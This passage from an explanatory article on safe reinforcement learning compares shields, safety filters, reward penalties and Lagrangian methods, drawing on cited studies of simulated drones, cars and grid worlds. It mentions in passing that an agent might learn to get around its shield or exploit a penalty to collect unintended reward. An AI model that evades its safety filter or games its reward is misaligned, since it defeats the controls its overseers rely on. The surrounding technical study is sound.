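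For example, suppose each trip starts at a northern or a southern entrance with equal probability. Each entrance has a ledge with a 5% risk and a safe detour, and the limit on total risk is 2.5%. A policy that takes only one of the ledges has a total risk of 2.5%, which meets the limit, but a policy that takes both has a total risk of 5%. When the robot is at the northern entrance, the shield has no information about what it would have done at the southern one. The shield must therefore either permit both ledges, which allows the unsafe policy, or block at least one, which rules out a safe policy.

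This can reduce the return. If the southern ledge takes only 2 steps, it returns 17 instead of 15. The best safe policy uses the southern ledge and the northern detour, for an average of 13.5. A shield that permits only the northern ledge limits the robot to 12.5, so the method lowers the best safe return by 1.

Heck and colleagues propose saturated shields, which permit as much as they can without becoming unsafe. An environment usually has several such shields, so the designer still has to choose among them. Their program approaches one by permitting more of the choices seen in the agent's past behaviour, as long as the total risk stays within a set limit. They tested it on an agent that had learned, without regard to safety, to cross a slippery corridor beside a pit. A zero-risk shield permitted only 2% of this agent's actions. The new shield permitted 20% with a risk limit of 10%, and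 97% with a limit of 20%. These percentages measure how much freedom the agent had, not what return it could reach.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by having the agent divide the risk budget in advance. Before the robot knows where the trip starts, it can assign a 5% allowance to the southern entrance and none to the northern one, which gives it the full 13.5. In four of their test environments, the highest possible return is 1, even without a safety requirement. The shielded agent reached 1 or almost 1 there with risk limits of 1% or 5%, so the requirement and the method together reduced the return very little.

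### A fixed filter and a safe start

The filtered process is an ordinary MDP only if a given proposal in a given state always has the same probability of each result. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits its convergence claim to shields that do not change over time. If the designer updates the shield while the agent learns, the condition fails, though the theorem can apply to training after the updates stop. A shield with a risk budget can also treat the same proposal in the same state differently, depending on how much budget remains. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues restore the condition by making the remaining budget part of the state.

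The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts inside the maximal safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy can reduce the probability of failure to zero from any state outside it, so no filter can guarantee safety there. A drone that a freak gust has pushed out of the set needs a fallback, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests braking, landing or taking the safest action available. The theorem does not cover the return in such cases.

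### Keeping the filter after training

The filter has to stay on after training, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions. Adding a filter only after training can also fail. Suppose the filter replaces a step onto the ledge with standing still. A robot that trained without the filter keeps trying to step onto the ledge, the filter stops it each time, and it never reaches the goal. If it had trained with the filter, it would have learned that standing still loses a point per step and that the detour leads to the goal.

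Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, analyse filters that execute the safe action closest to the proposed one, which may not be the best safe action. If an agent driving a car proposes a right turn but that road is closed, the smallest correction might send the car straight into a dead end, when the best safe choice is to turn left. They show that this can happen with Q-learning even if the agent has exact Q-values for every safe action. They avoid this by choosing the safe action with the highest Q-value.

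This is consistent with Oh and colleagues, because the agent assigns Q-values differently in the two papers. In the filtered process, the agent records each result under the action it proposed, so its value for "turn right" accounts for ending up in the dead end. In the case Gros and colleagues analyse, the agent has reliable values only for safe actions, and its value for "turn right" can be badly wrong.

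### Finding the best policy in practice

The theorem preserves an algorithm's existing convergence guarantee but doesn't create one. Oh and colleagues list Q-learning with a table of values among the algorithms the theorem covers. Algorithms that use large neural networks usually have no guarantee of finding the best policy. If they settle on a mediocre one, the theorem guarantees only that the filtered agent will be equally mediocre in the real environment.

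A filter can also make the best policy harder to find. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study a problem they call action aliasing. Suppose a car can safely steer at most 10 degrees to the right, and the best angle is 5 degrees. The filter changes proposals of 20, 30 and 40 degrees to 10, so they all earn the same reward. If a learner proposes 30 degrees and then tries slightly less, its reward stays the same, so it has no signal to steer less.

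Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with such a filter. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or as the last step of its own policy. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same for both. Aliasing does more harm in the second approach, where the learner computes how its proposed action affects the executed one, because the effect is often zero. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With suitable remedies, the second approach matched or outperformed the first in a range of environments.

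### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, a car drives to a fixed target while avoiding four pillars and staying inside a square wall. In the Circle task, the car must also stay inside the wall, and it earns more reward the faster it drives around a circle and the closer it stays to the line.

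They trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, under two filters. Both use a backup policy and a safety value function that the researchers had trained beforehand:

- The value-based filter uses the learned function to estimate whether the proposed action is safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy. It accepts the action if the simulated car comes almost to a halt without an accident.

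The comparison methods were CPO, which uses a cost budget, and SAC without a filter. Unfiltered SAC had no explicit safety constraint, but a violation ended the episode and so cut off further reward. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | About the same as with the other filter | Highest |
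| SAC, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About the same as with the other filter | Well below the rollout-based filter |
| SAC, no filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | No higher than with a filter | Well below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very low; still below the rollout-based filter after longer training |

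The rollout-based filter had no violations because a stationary car is safe in these tasks, and the filter accepted an action only after finding a way to stop afterwards. The value-based filter relied on a neural network's estimate, which was sometimes wrong. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training and leave out the safety policy's 2 million training steps.

These results show that an imperfect filter can work well, but they are a weak test of the theorem. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, and the experiments do not establish the best safe return. Staying safe also probably reduces the best possible return only slightly in these tasks. The circle lies inside the wall, and on Goal the car can often take the shortest path without meeting an obstacle. As with the drone in the wind, the higher return on Circle probably means that the unfiltered agent had not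 reached its optimum.

### Where returns fall

The ledge example lets us quantify different losses. In the third row, the trip ends after 30 steps if the robot has not arrived.

| Requirement | Filter | Return | Cost of the requirement | Cost of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fall | Perfect | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Never fall | Coarse map that forces a 14-step detour | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Never fall | Added after training, stops the robot at the ledge | −30 | 5 | 40 |
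| Fall on at most 2% of trips | Shield with a risk budget | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Fall on at most 2% of trips | Blocks every action with a risk above 2% | 10 | 3 | 2 |

In the drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield's effect depended on how much risk it tolerated. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route. A shield that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps only kept the drone slightly further from the buildings. A shield that tolerated no risk forced it to take the long way around, which earned a lower reward.

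The return lost by taking the longer route is due to the safety requirement if the designer needs zero risk, but it is due to the method if a 3% risk would have been acceptable and the designer chose 0 to be cautious.

A conservative backup policy is a clearer case of shielding itself lowering the return. In model predictive shielding (MPS), the shield simulates the agent's proposed action and checks whether the backup policy could still bring the system to a safe stop afterwards. If not, the backup policy takes over. It typically brakes or moves away from the obstacle, even if the agent could have steered around it.

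*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of this loss called recovery regret. In each state where the backup policy takes over, the loss is the difference between the best possible return and the return from taking the backup action once and acting optimally afterwards. Recovery regret averages this difference over the states the agent visits, counting zero wherever the backup policy does not intervene.

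DMPS replaces the backup action with the first step of a short plan. A planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximizes the sum of the reward over the next few steps and the learned Q-value at the end. The original backup policy must be able to recover from every state along the plan. The agent also learns from the planner's actions and receives a large penalty whenever it triggers the shield.

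Banerjee and colleagues prove that with an ideal planner, recovery regret shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ, where n is the number of steps planned. This guarantee is weak for short plans, since γⁿ is still 0.95 with γ = 0.99 and the five-step plans they used.

In practice, five steps helped a lot. On eight tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per episode with DMPS and 90 times with MPS, a reduction of 76%. Across all 13 tasks, the average return was 21.3 with DMPS and 15.1 with MPS, so DMPS's was 41% higher. The paper reports a 29% higher return, but 29% is how much lower MPS's return was. The two methods did equally well on several easier tasks, but not on the hardest, in which the agent had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. In one version of that task, DMPS returned 13.0 and MPS −0.9, because the MPS shield kept pushing the agent back from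 the first opening.

This gap is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues. MPS and DMPS use the same test to decide which actions are safe, so an MPS agent could have proposed the planner's actions itself, and the shield would have allowed them. Both can therefore reach the same best return. MPS fell short because its backup policy kept the agent from exploring the routes it needed to learn.

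DMPS needs an environment without randomness and a perfect model of it, and planning took about 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened. It also does not enlarge the set of states from which the backup policy can recover, so if the only good route leaves that set, DMPS blocks it, however good its planner is.

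## Does a shield speed up or slow down learning?

A shield can change how many interactions an agent needs to reach the best achievable return, even when it leaves that return unchanged. In most experiments, agents learn faster with a shield, especially where accidents would otherwise end most episodes before the agent earned any reward. But a shield keeps the agent from experiencing part of the environment, and if it replaces the agent's actions, it can make it harder to tell which action led to which reward.

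### Longer episodes, missing experience

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it often has an accident before it finds anything worth learning. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away, an accident ends the episode, and each random step has a 10% chance of causing one. Only 12% of episodes (0.9^20) last long enough to reach the goal. With a shield that prevents every accident, all of them do, which gives the agent about eight times as many chances to reach it. If each step has only a 1% chance of an accident, 82% of episodes last long enough without a shield, so adding one helps little.

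*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps.

Their shields also block dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. In an example from the paper, the agent's first move takes it into one of three regions. The first is a dead end, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small risk of disaster. A random agent enters the second in only a third of episodes, while a shielded agent always does. Some of the time saved therefore comes from avoiding dead ends, which can be safe.

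However, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task. A driving agent that has never skidded has no data on how the car handles in a skid. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a badly designed shield can make an agent too conservative.

### Which actions the agent gets to try

Krasowski and colleagues divide shields into three kinds. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe action or a fixed fail-safe one, projection swaps it for the closest safe action, and masking, their name for pre-shielding, lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

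These methods give the agent different experience even when they enforce the same safety rule. Suppose an untrained agent picks a steering angle between −20 and 20 degrees, with every angle equally likely, and only angles between −10 and 10 are safe. Half of its choices are then unsafe.

- With random replacement, the shield redraws each unsafe angle from the safe range, so all safe angles are still equally likely.
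- With fail-safe replacement, where the fail-safe action is to steer straight ahead, the car drives straight on half of all steps.
- With projection, the car steers at exactly −10 degrees on a quarter of steps and at exactly 10 degrees on another quarter.
- With masking, the agent's whole range shrinks to fit the safe one. A choice of 20 becomes 10 and a choice of 12 becomes 6, so all safe angles are equally likely.

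Projection gathers a lot of data at the edge of the safe range. This is useful if the best angle is 10 degrees but wasteful if it is close to 0. Krasowski and colleagues also found that an action on the edge often leads to a state with few safe actions. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have almost no choice left.

Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one encourages exploration, but it stops the agent from using what it has learned at that step. A fail-safe action can be worse, because it may leave the robot stuck, as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

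Masking does not interfere with how the agent explores. It is also simple when the list of actions is short, because the program removes the blocked actions and scales up the probabilities of the others. If an agent would go left 50% of the time, straight on 30% and right 20%, and the shield blocks right, the probabilities become 62.5% for left and 37.5% for straight on. Masking is harder for continuous actions. The version Krasowski and colleagues propose requires a safe range with the same centre as the full range, as in the steering example, so it may have to exclude many safe actions.

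A mismatch between the chosen and executed actions matters more for on-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which assume that their data come from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning and SAC, can also learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

### What the agent records after an intervention

After each step, the agent stores a tuple containing the state, an action, the next state and the reward. If a shield has replaced the action, the designer has to decide which action to store and whether to change the reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options.

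Suppose the robot stands at the fork and proposes taking the ledge, but the shield sends it on the detour instead. The robot reaches the first point of the detour and receives the usual reward of −1. The designer may also subtract a penalty, here 3, for proposing an unsafe action.

| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Ledge | −1 |
| Adaption penalty | Ledge | −4 |
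| Safe action | Detour | −1 |
| Both | Ledge, and detour as a separate entry | −4 for the ledge, −1 for the detour |

From the first point of the detour, the robot can still earn 11. With the naive tuple, it learns a value of −1 + 11 = 10 for proposing the ledge, the same as for the detour, so it has no reason to stop proposing the ledge. With the adaption penalty, the value of the ledge falls to 7 and the robot learns to prefer the detour. With the safe action tuple, it learns the correct value of the detour but nothing about the ledge. If its initial estimate for the ledge was too high, the robot may keep proposing it. With both entries recorded, the robot learns a value of 7 for the ledge and 10 for the detour.

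Experts disagree about whether the training tuple should contain the action the agent proposed or the action that was executed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the network that estimates the value of actions, learn from the executed action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also recommends linking the reward to the action the shield chose. But Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, say an on-policy algorithm must store the action it proposed.

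Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated four-rotor drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to hold its position despite random disturbances. They trained it with five algorithms, counting PPO for discrete and continuous actions separately, with ten random seeds for each algorithm. All the shields used the same set of safe states, and no shielded drone ever left it. The unshielded drones still had violations after training converged.

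With the naive tuple, random replacement earned a higher average reward than projection or masking, and its shield intervened less often. Adding a constant penalty for unsafe proposals (the adaption penalty) gave the best results with both replacement and projection, and these agents outperformed the average unshielded agent. Recording the safe action, with or without the penalty, helped with projection but made replacement worse, especially with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more than projection does, so the recorded action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. They recommend the adaption penalty where possible, and the safe action tuple only for off-policy algorithms. The textbook's advice therefore suits SAC, which is off-policy, better than PPO, which is on-policy.

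A larger study by Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, also favours replacement. They trained 880 agents with PPO or SAC, using ten random seeds for each setting. The shields that helped learning most switched to a backup controller when the system was about to leave a safe set computed in advance. Shields that made the smallest possible correction helped less. PPO benefited more from shielding than SAC did.

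Markgraf and colleagues report that penalties proportional to the size of the shield's correction often work better than constant ones. Proportional penalties reduce the effect of action aliasing, because proposals closer to the safe range are penalized less. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other environments, or may fail because the agent finds an unintended way to collect reward. Designers can also try to offset a shield's slowdown with potential-based shaping, which adds hints to the reward without changing which policy is best.

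### How much faster shielded agents learn

The first experiments with shields in reinforcement learning, by Alshiekh and colleagues in 2017, mostly showed faster learning. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy much sooner with a shield than without one. A simulated car with a shield learned more quickly to drive around a block and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, a submarine arcade game, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface but did not change how well the agent played.

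They also tested a robot that had to visit two regions of a grid in a fixed order without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. Only the robot that gave the shield a ranking of three actions at each step, and received no penalties for unsafe choices, found the shortest path. Shielded robots that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on longer paths. Penalties, which helped on the quadrotor, did not help here. Some of the faster learning in the grid experiments also came from the ranking itself, since a robot that ranks three actions can update its estimates for up to four actions after a single step.

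More recent demonstrations show larger differences. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded and unshielded agents eventually earned similar rewards, averaged over five runs, but the shielded agent got there in a fraction of the time and without any collisions.

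*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduced MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds for testing shields. In one, an agent has to cross ground near lava, where it has a 10% chance of slipping. Agents with shields that tolerated a risk of 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early in training with few accidents. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In another grid world, an opponent patrols a fixed route. An agent whose shield tolerated no risk quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably and its reward stayed low. Each result is an average over five runs.

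These grid worlds are favourable to shields. The shields used masking, so the agents never had to learn from a replaced action. In MiniGridSafe, the software also generates the shield's model from the environment, so the model is correct by construction. Where the main difficulty is avoiding an opponent, a shield solves most of the problem before training starts.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a filter corrects continuous actions. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, within limits on position, speed and tilt. Their predictive filter made the smallest correction that kept the drone safe, and the drone received a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. The table shows averages over five training runs. The highest possible return is 250.

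| Training | Training steps with a violation | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Computing time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67.0% | 210 | 222 | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty with weight 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty with weight 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 | 13.5 ms |

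The filter did not eliminate violations during training because the researchers had softened the limits slightly so that it could always find a solution. With the filter on, the final returns were close together. The best filtered training scored only 2% more than the best training with a violation penalty, well within the variation between runs.

The difference in speed was larger. Training without a filter or penalty needed 2.5 times as many interactions as filtered training to pass a return of 200, and the fastest version that penalised violations needed 1.8 times as many. Oh and colleagues' simulated car also learned the Circle task faster with a good filter.

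Besides filtering, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the filter to choose starting positions from which the drone could stay safe. When they tested each change separately, safer starting positions alone made learning considerably faster.

Hamilton and colleagues had already tried to replicate earlier comparisons and found that some researchers had given only the safe agents easier starting positions, or had tuned the settings of only the safe methods. Once they corrected for such differences, almost all of the reported advantages disappeared.

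Counting only training steps also leaves out the work of building the shield's model. For tests on a real drone, for example, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues fitted the filter's model to data from flights without a filter. An agent given a model of what is dangerous should need fewer samples than one that has to learn it, so part of the advantage comes from this initial information.

### Where a shield makes little difference

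A shield keeps the agent away from danger but does not guide it towards the goal. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that even a shield that ensures the agent eventually reaches its goal does not limit how long this takes.

In Evade, one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to reach a goal without colliding with a moving robot. An agent acting at random succeeded about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. Training with a shield improved the result only slightly. The shield rarely blocked an action, and the actions it did block seldom led to a collision when the unshielded agent took them.

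A shield's benefit also depends on how hard the task is without help. All six of Carr and colleagues' tasks gave rewards rarely and hid part of the state. In one task, Avoid, an agent without a shield or other help from the model learned to wait in a corner, where the moving robots could not reach it, and earned −100. The best possible reward was 991. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, even unshielded ones quickly learned the best policy in every task.

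The most rewarding behaviour can also be close to danger. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the position limits 5% inside the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. A drone trained without the filter kept trying to cross the limits and the filter kept pushing it back, which made its flight jerky and reduced its return from 222 to 200. In such tasks the filter intervenes often even after training, so it matters more that the agent can learn from the interventions. If the rewards are far from any danger, the agent has less reason to propose unsafe actions as it improves, and the choice of learning tuple should matter less.

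Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the speed advantage of filtered training grew as the drone became harder to keep safe. This is consistent with the grid-world results. A shield saves the most samples when danger is common and hard to avoid, provided the agent can still find the reward within the shield's limits.

### Agents that rely on the shield

An agent that trains with a shield may never learn to act safely without it. If the robot at the fork learned from naive tuples and settled on proposing the ledge, it will walk onto the ledge once someone removes the shield.

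This effect was large in the drone experiment when the correction penalty had a weight of 1: the drone's return fell from 214 to 31 when the researchers removed the filter. With a weight of 10, the average return did not fall. Every version broke the limits without the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. In theory, a penalty of any size should teach the agent to propose only safe actions, because it could avoid the penalty by proposing the corrected action itself.

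Hamilton and colleagues tested each of their agents with and without the shield, and concluded that training with a shield always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. The learning algorithm also matters. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that some common algorithms completely ignore changes to their actions, while others learn to avoid changes that reduce their reward. An agent of the second type might learn to avoid interventions by acting safely, but it might also learn to get around the shield.

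Carr and colleagues tried removing the shield during training. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes on each task, with at most one violation per episode. Without a shield, an average of 3,153 episodes contained a violation. That number fell to 1,867 when they switched the shield off after the first 1,000 episodes, and to 27 when they phased it out by applying it with a gradually falling probability. The last figure is low partly because the shield was still active some of the time. But the difference remained after training, when they counted 1,023 violations for agents that had never had a shield, 502 after the sudden switch-off and 5 after the gradual one.

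Phasing out a shield lets the agent learn from a few bad outcomes while it still behaves mostly safely. This makes sense if the shield is overcautious and an occasional violation is tolerable. If no violation is acceptable, the shield has to stay on, and training should produce an agent that works well with it. For this reason, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, uses the same shield during and after training. The robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions.

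Tests on a real drone support training with the filter, though penalizing violations instead worked almost as well. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers in simulation, then flew each one five times with the filter on. The controller trained with neither the filter nor the penalty scored 264 out of a possible 375. The best one trained with the filter scored 316, and one trained with only the penalty scored 312.

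### Computing time

A shield can reduce the number of samples an agent needs and still make training take longer. The extra time depends mainly on when the program does the safety calculations. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shields for their grids, car and water tank in about two seconds or less, and Carr and colleagues needed a few minutes. Pranger and Könighofer also compute all the risks once, before training, and store them, so the agent only has to look them up during training.

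When the program has to check actions during training, masking can take a lot of computation because it requires identifying every safe action. Replacing an unsafe action with a fail-safe one only requires checking the action the agent proposed. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem, and Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left the problem without a solution, so the filter needed a backup.

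In the figure-of-eight experiment, filtered training needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, but each step took about five times as long, so it used about twice as much computing time. Whether the filter saves time overall depends on how long a step takes without it. In the more detailed simulator that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used to prepare for the real flights, each step already took about 14 milliseconds, and the filter added only 2. The real drone received a new command every 40 milliseconds, so a filter that fast would not have slowed it down.

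## Penalising unsafe behaviour through the reward

An agent that loses reward each time it enters an unsafe state learns to avoid such states by finding that they lower its return. Unlike a shield, a penalty doesn't block any action, so the agent can still enter an unsafe state, and it will if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the ledge example, a robot that falls has so far lost only the reward of 20 at the goal. If the designer adds a penalty K for landing in the pit, the ledge returns 15 − 0.05K on average, while the detour still returns 10. The detour is therefore better only if K exceeds 100. With a penalty of 99, the optimal policy still takes the ledge on every trip and falls as often as it would with no penalty.

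The threshold is the extra return from the risky route divided by its extra risk, here 5 / 0.05. Rarer accidents therefore tend to need larger penalties. If the chance of falling were 0.5%, the ledge would return 15.9 and the penalty would have to exceed 5.9 / 0.005 = 1,180. A designer who doesn't know the risk can't calculate the threshold.

If the designer allows falls on 2% of trips, the best policy within that budget takes the ledge on 40% of trips, but no fixed penalty makes it the only optimal policy. With a penalty below 100 the robot always takes the ledge, and above 100 it never does. At exactly 100, both routes return 10 after the penalty, and so does every random mixture of them. A penalty of 101 keeps the robot within the budget, but its return before penalties is 10, compared with 12 for the best policy.

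### Penalties that are always large enough

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a sufficient penalty that doesn't depend on the value of each route. It assumes an environment without randomness, rewards between r_min and r_max, and a discount factor γ below 1. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step.

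Thomas and colleagues also assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. Their proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn r_max for H steps and then −C for ever, which is worth (r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever and earn at least r_min at every step, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ).
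3. The second amount is larger whenever C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With a penalty above this bound, an optimal policy always takes a safe action if there is one. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and H is 10, C must exceed 0.106 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. With H = 100, the equivalent single penalty is 173. Discounting reduces the effect of a distant accident, so the penalty must be larger to compensate.

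The theorem doesn't cover the ledge, where the fall is random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, but their algebra divides by a quantity that is negative under their definitions, so it gives no usable bound. Random environments pose a general difficulty, because the penalty needed to separate two actions grows without limit as the difference in their risk shrinks.

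*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by including the difference in risk in the formula. Its tasks have no discounting and end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. The reward for entering an unsafe state, called the Minmax penalty, is either the lowest reward in the task or (lowest reward − highest reward) × diameter / controllability, whichever is lower.

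The diameter is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end the episode. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two policies, take the state in which their chances of ending safely differ most. Controllability is the smallest of these differences over all pairs of policies. As written, this is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the formula only makes sense for policies that differ in safety.

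Their example is a chain in which every step costs 1. From the start, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away in the other direction. If moves never go wrong, the agent can end the episode at a cost of 1 by entering the unsafe state, or at a cost of 2 by reaching the goal. The penalty therefore has to exceed 2. The formula also gives 2, from a reward range of 1, a diameter of 2 and a controllability of 1. If moves go wrong 40% of the time, controllability drops to 0.2 and the formula gives a penalty of 10. At 50%, the agent's choice doesn't affect its safety, so no penalty can help.

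Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any penalty smaller than the one their formula gives makes the optimal policy unsafe, but the ledge is a counterexample. Rewards there range from −1 to 19 (for the step that reaches the goal), the diameter is 10 and the controllability is 0.05, so the formula gives a penalty of 4,000, although 101 is enough to make the optimal policy safe. The formula is therefore best used as a safe upper estimate.

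Computing the penalty exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves, so their agent starts with a penalty of 0 and raises it to the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, the learned penalty led to far fewer collisions than CPO or a Lagrangian method (explained below), both with a cost budget of zero. The robot also earned less reward because it took longer routes.

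### Learning from harm already done

Even a penalty of the right size doesn't prevent accidents during training. As Thomas and colleagues note, a model-free agent typically has to experience some violations before it learns to avoid them.

Suppose the robot tries each route once and then always takes the one with the higher average return so far. Every successful walk along the ledge returns 16, so the robot keeps using the ledge until it falls, which happens on average on the 20th walk. If the first fall happens on walk n, the ledge's average return drops to 16 − (20 + K) / n. With K = 110, this is below 10 only if n is at most 21. There is a 34% chance that the first fall comes later than that, in which case the robot goes back to the ledge and falls at least once more. With K = 1,000, one fall is almost always enough to make the robot switch routes. A larger penalty can reduce the number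 of falls during training, but in this example the robot always falls at least once.

Experiments show the same problem. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Compared with no safety method, a Lagrangian method reduced the average cost during training only from 19.9 to 16.7. The paper's own method, which lets the agent observe its remaining safety budget, reduced it to 0.2, with only slightly lower task reward. In a similar navigation task, *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) found that CPO and two Lagrangian methods all made unsafe mistakes while learning. Its own method, which uses distance-sensor readings, made none.

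An agent can avoid some of this harm by practising in a learned model, where a violation does no damage. Thomas and colleagues' agent predicts ten steps ahead and receives the penalty for predicted violations as well as real ones. On four simulated walking and running robots, it achieved similar or higher returns than several model-free methods, with far fewer violations. The researchers first had to remove the constant "alive bonus" that standard versions of some of these tasks give for every step without a fall. This bonus acts as a penalty for falling, because a fall forfeits all future bonuses. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step has the same effect as a penalty of about 100.

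### When the penalty is too large

A penalty can also be so large that the agent gives up on the task. Suppose the detour carries a 0.5% risk of falling, and the robot can stand still until the trip ends after 30 steps, for a return of −30. The detour then returns 9.9 − 0.005K. It is the best choice for penalties between about 113 and 7,980, and standing still is best above that. That policy is necessary if the designer wants no falls at all, but if a 0.5% risk was acceptable, the robot has lost almost 40 points unnecessarily.

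*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in a task where a robot must press buttons while avoiding hazards. It compares the fixed penalty weights that suited cost limits of 25 and 10. Using the weight for the tighter limit reduced the average cost from 14.1 to 11.4, still above the limit of 10, and reduced the return from 3.8 to 0.3.

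A large penalty can also discourage exploration before the agent has learned the task. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) raise this risk in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* for robots that have to reach a target among obstacles, but they didn't test it, since they used only a penalty of 10. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid with lava, where one move in four was replaced by a random one. Small penalties led to policies that often ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues likewise found that a larger C reduced violations but slowed progress on the task.

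The range of useful penalties varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. Agents kept more than 75% of their penalty-free return up to a weight of 1 in the DarkRoom environment, 10 for a simulated car and the running robot HalfCheetah, and 30 for a simple point robot and the four-legged Ant.

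Large penalties also make learning less stable. With a penalty of 10,000, returns on the ledge have a standard deviation of about 2,200, so one fall can shift the agent's estimates by far more than the difference in return between two good routes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that a large penalty weight λ can also change the policy too much in a single update, and prevents this by dividing the whole objective, including the penalty, by 1 + λ.

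### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods spare the designer from choosing the penalty. The designer sets a cost budget d, as in a CMDP, and the algorithm looks for a penalty weight that keeps the agent within it. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent maximises its expected return minus λ times its expected cost, which is the same as learning from the reward r − λc. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the expected cost J_C and updates the multiplier:

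λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

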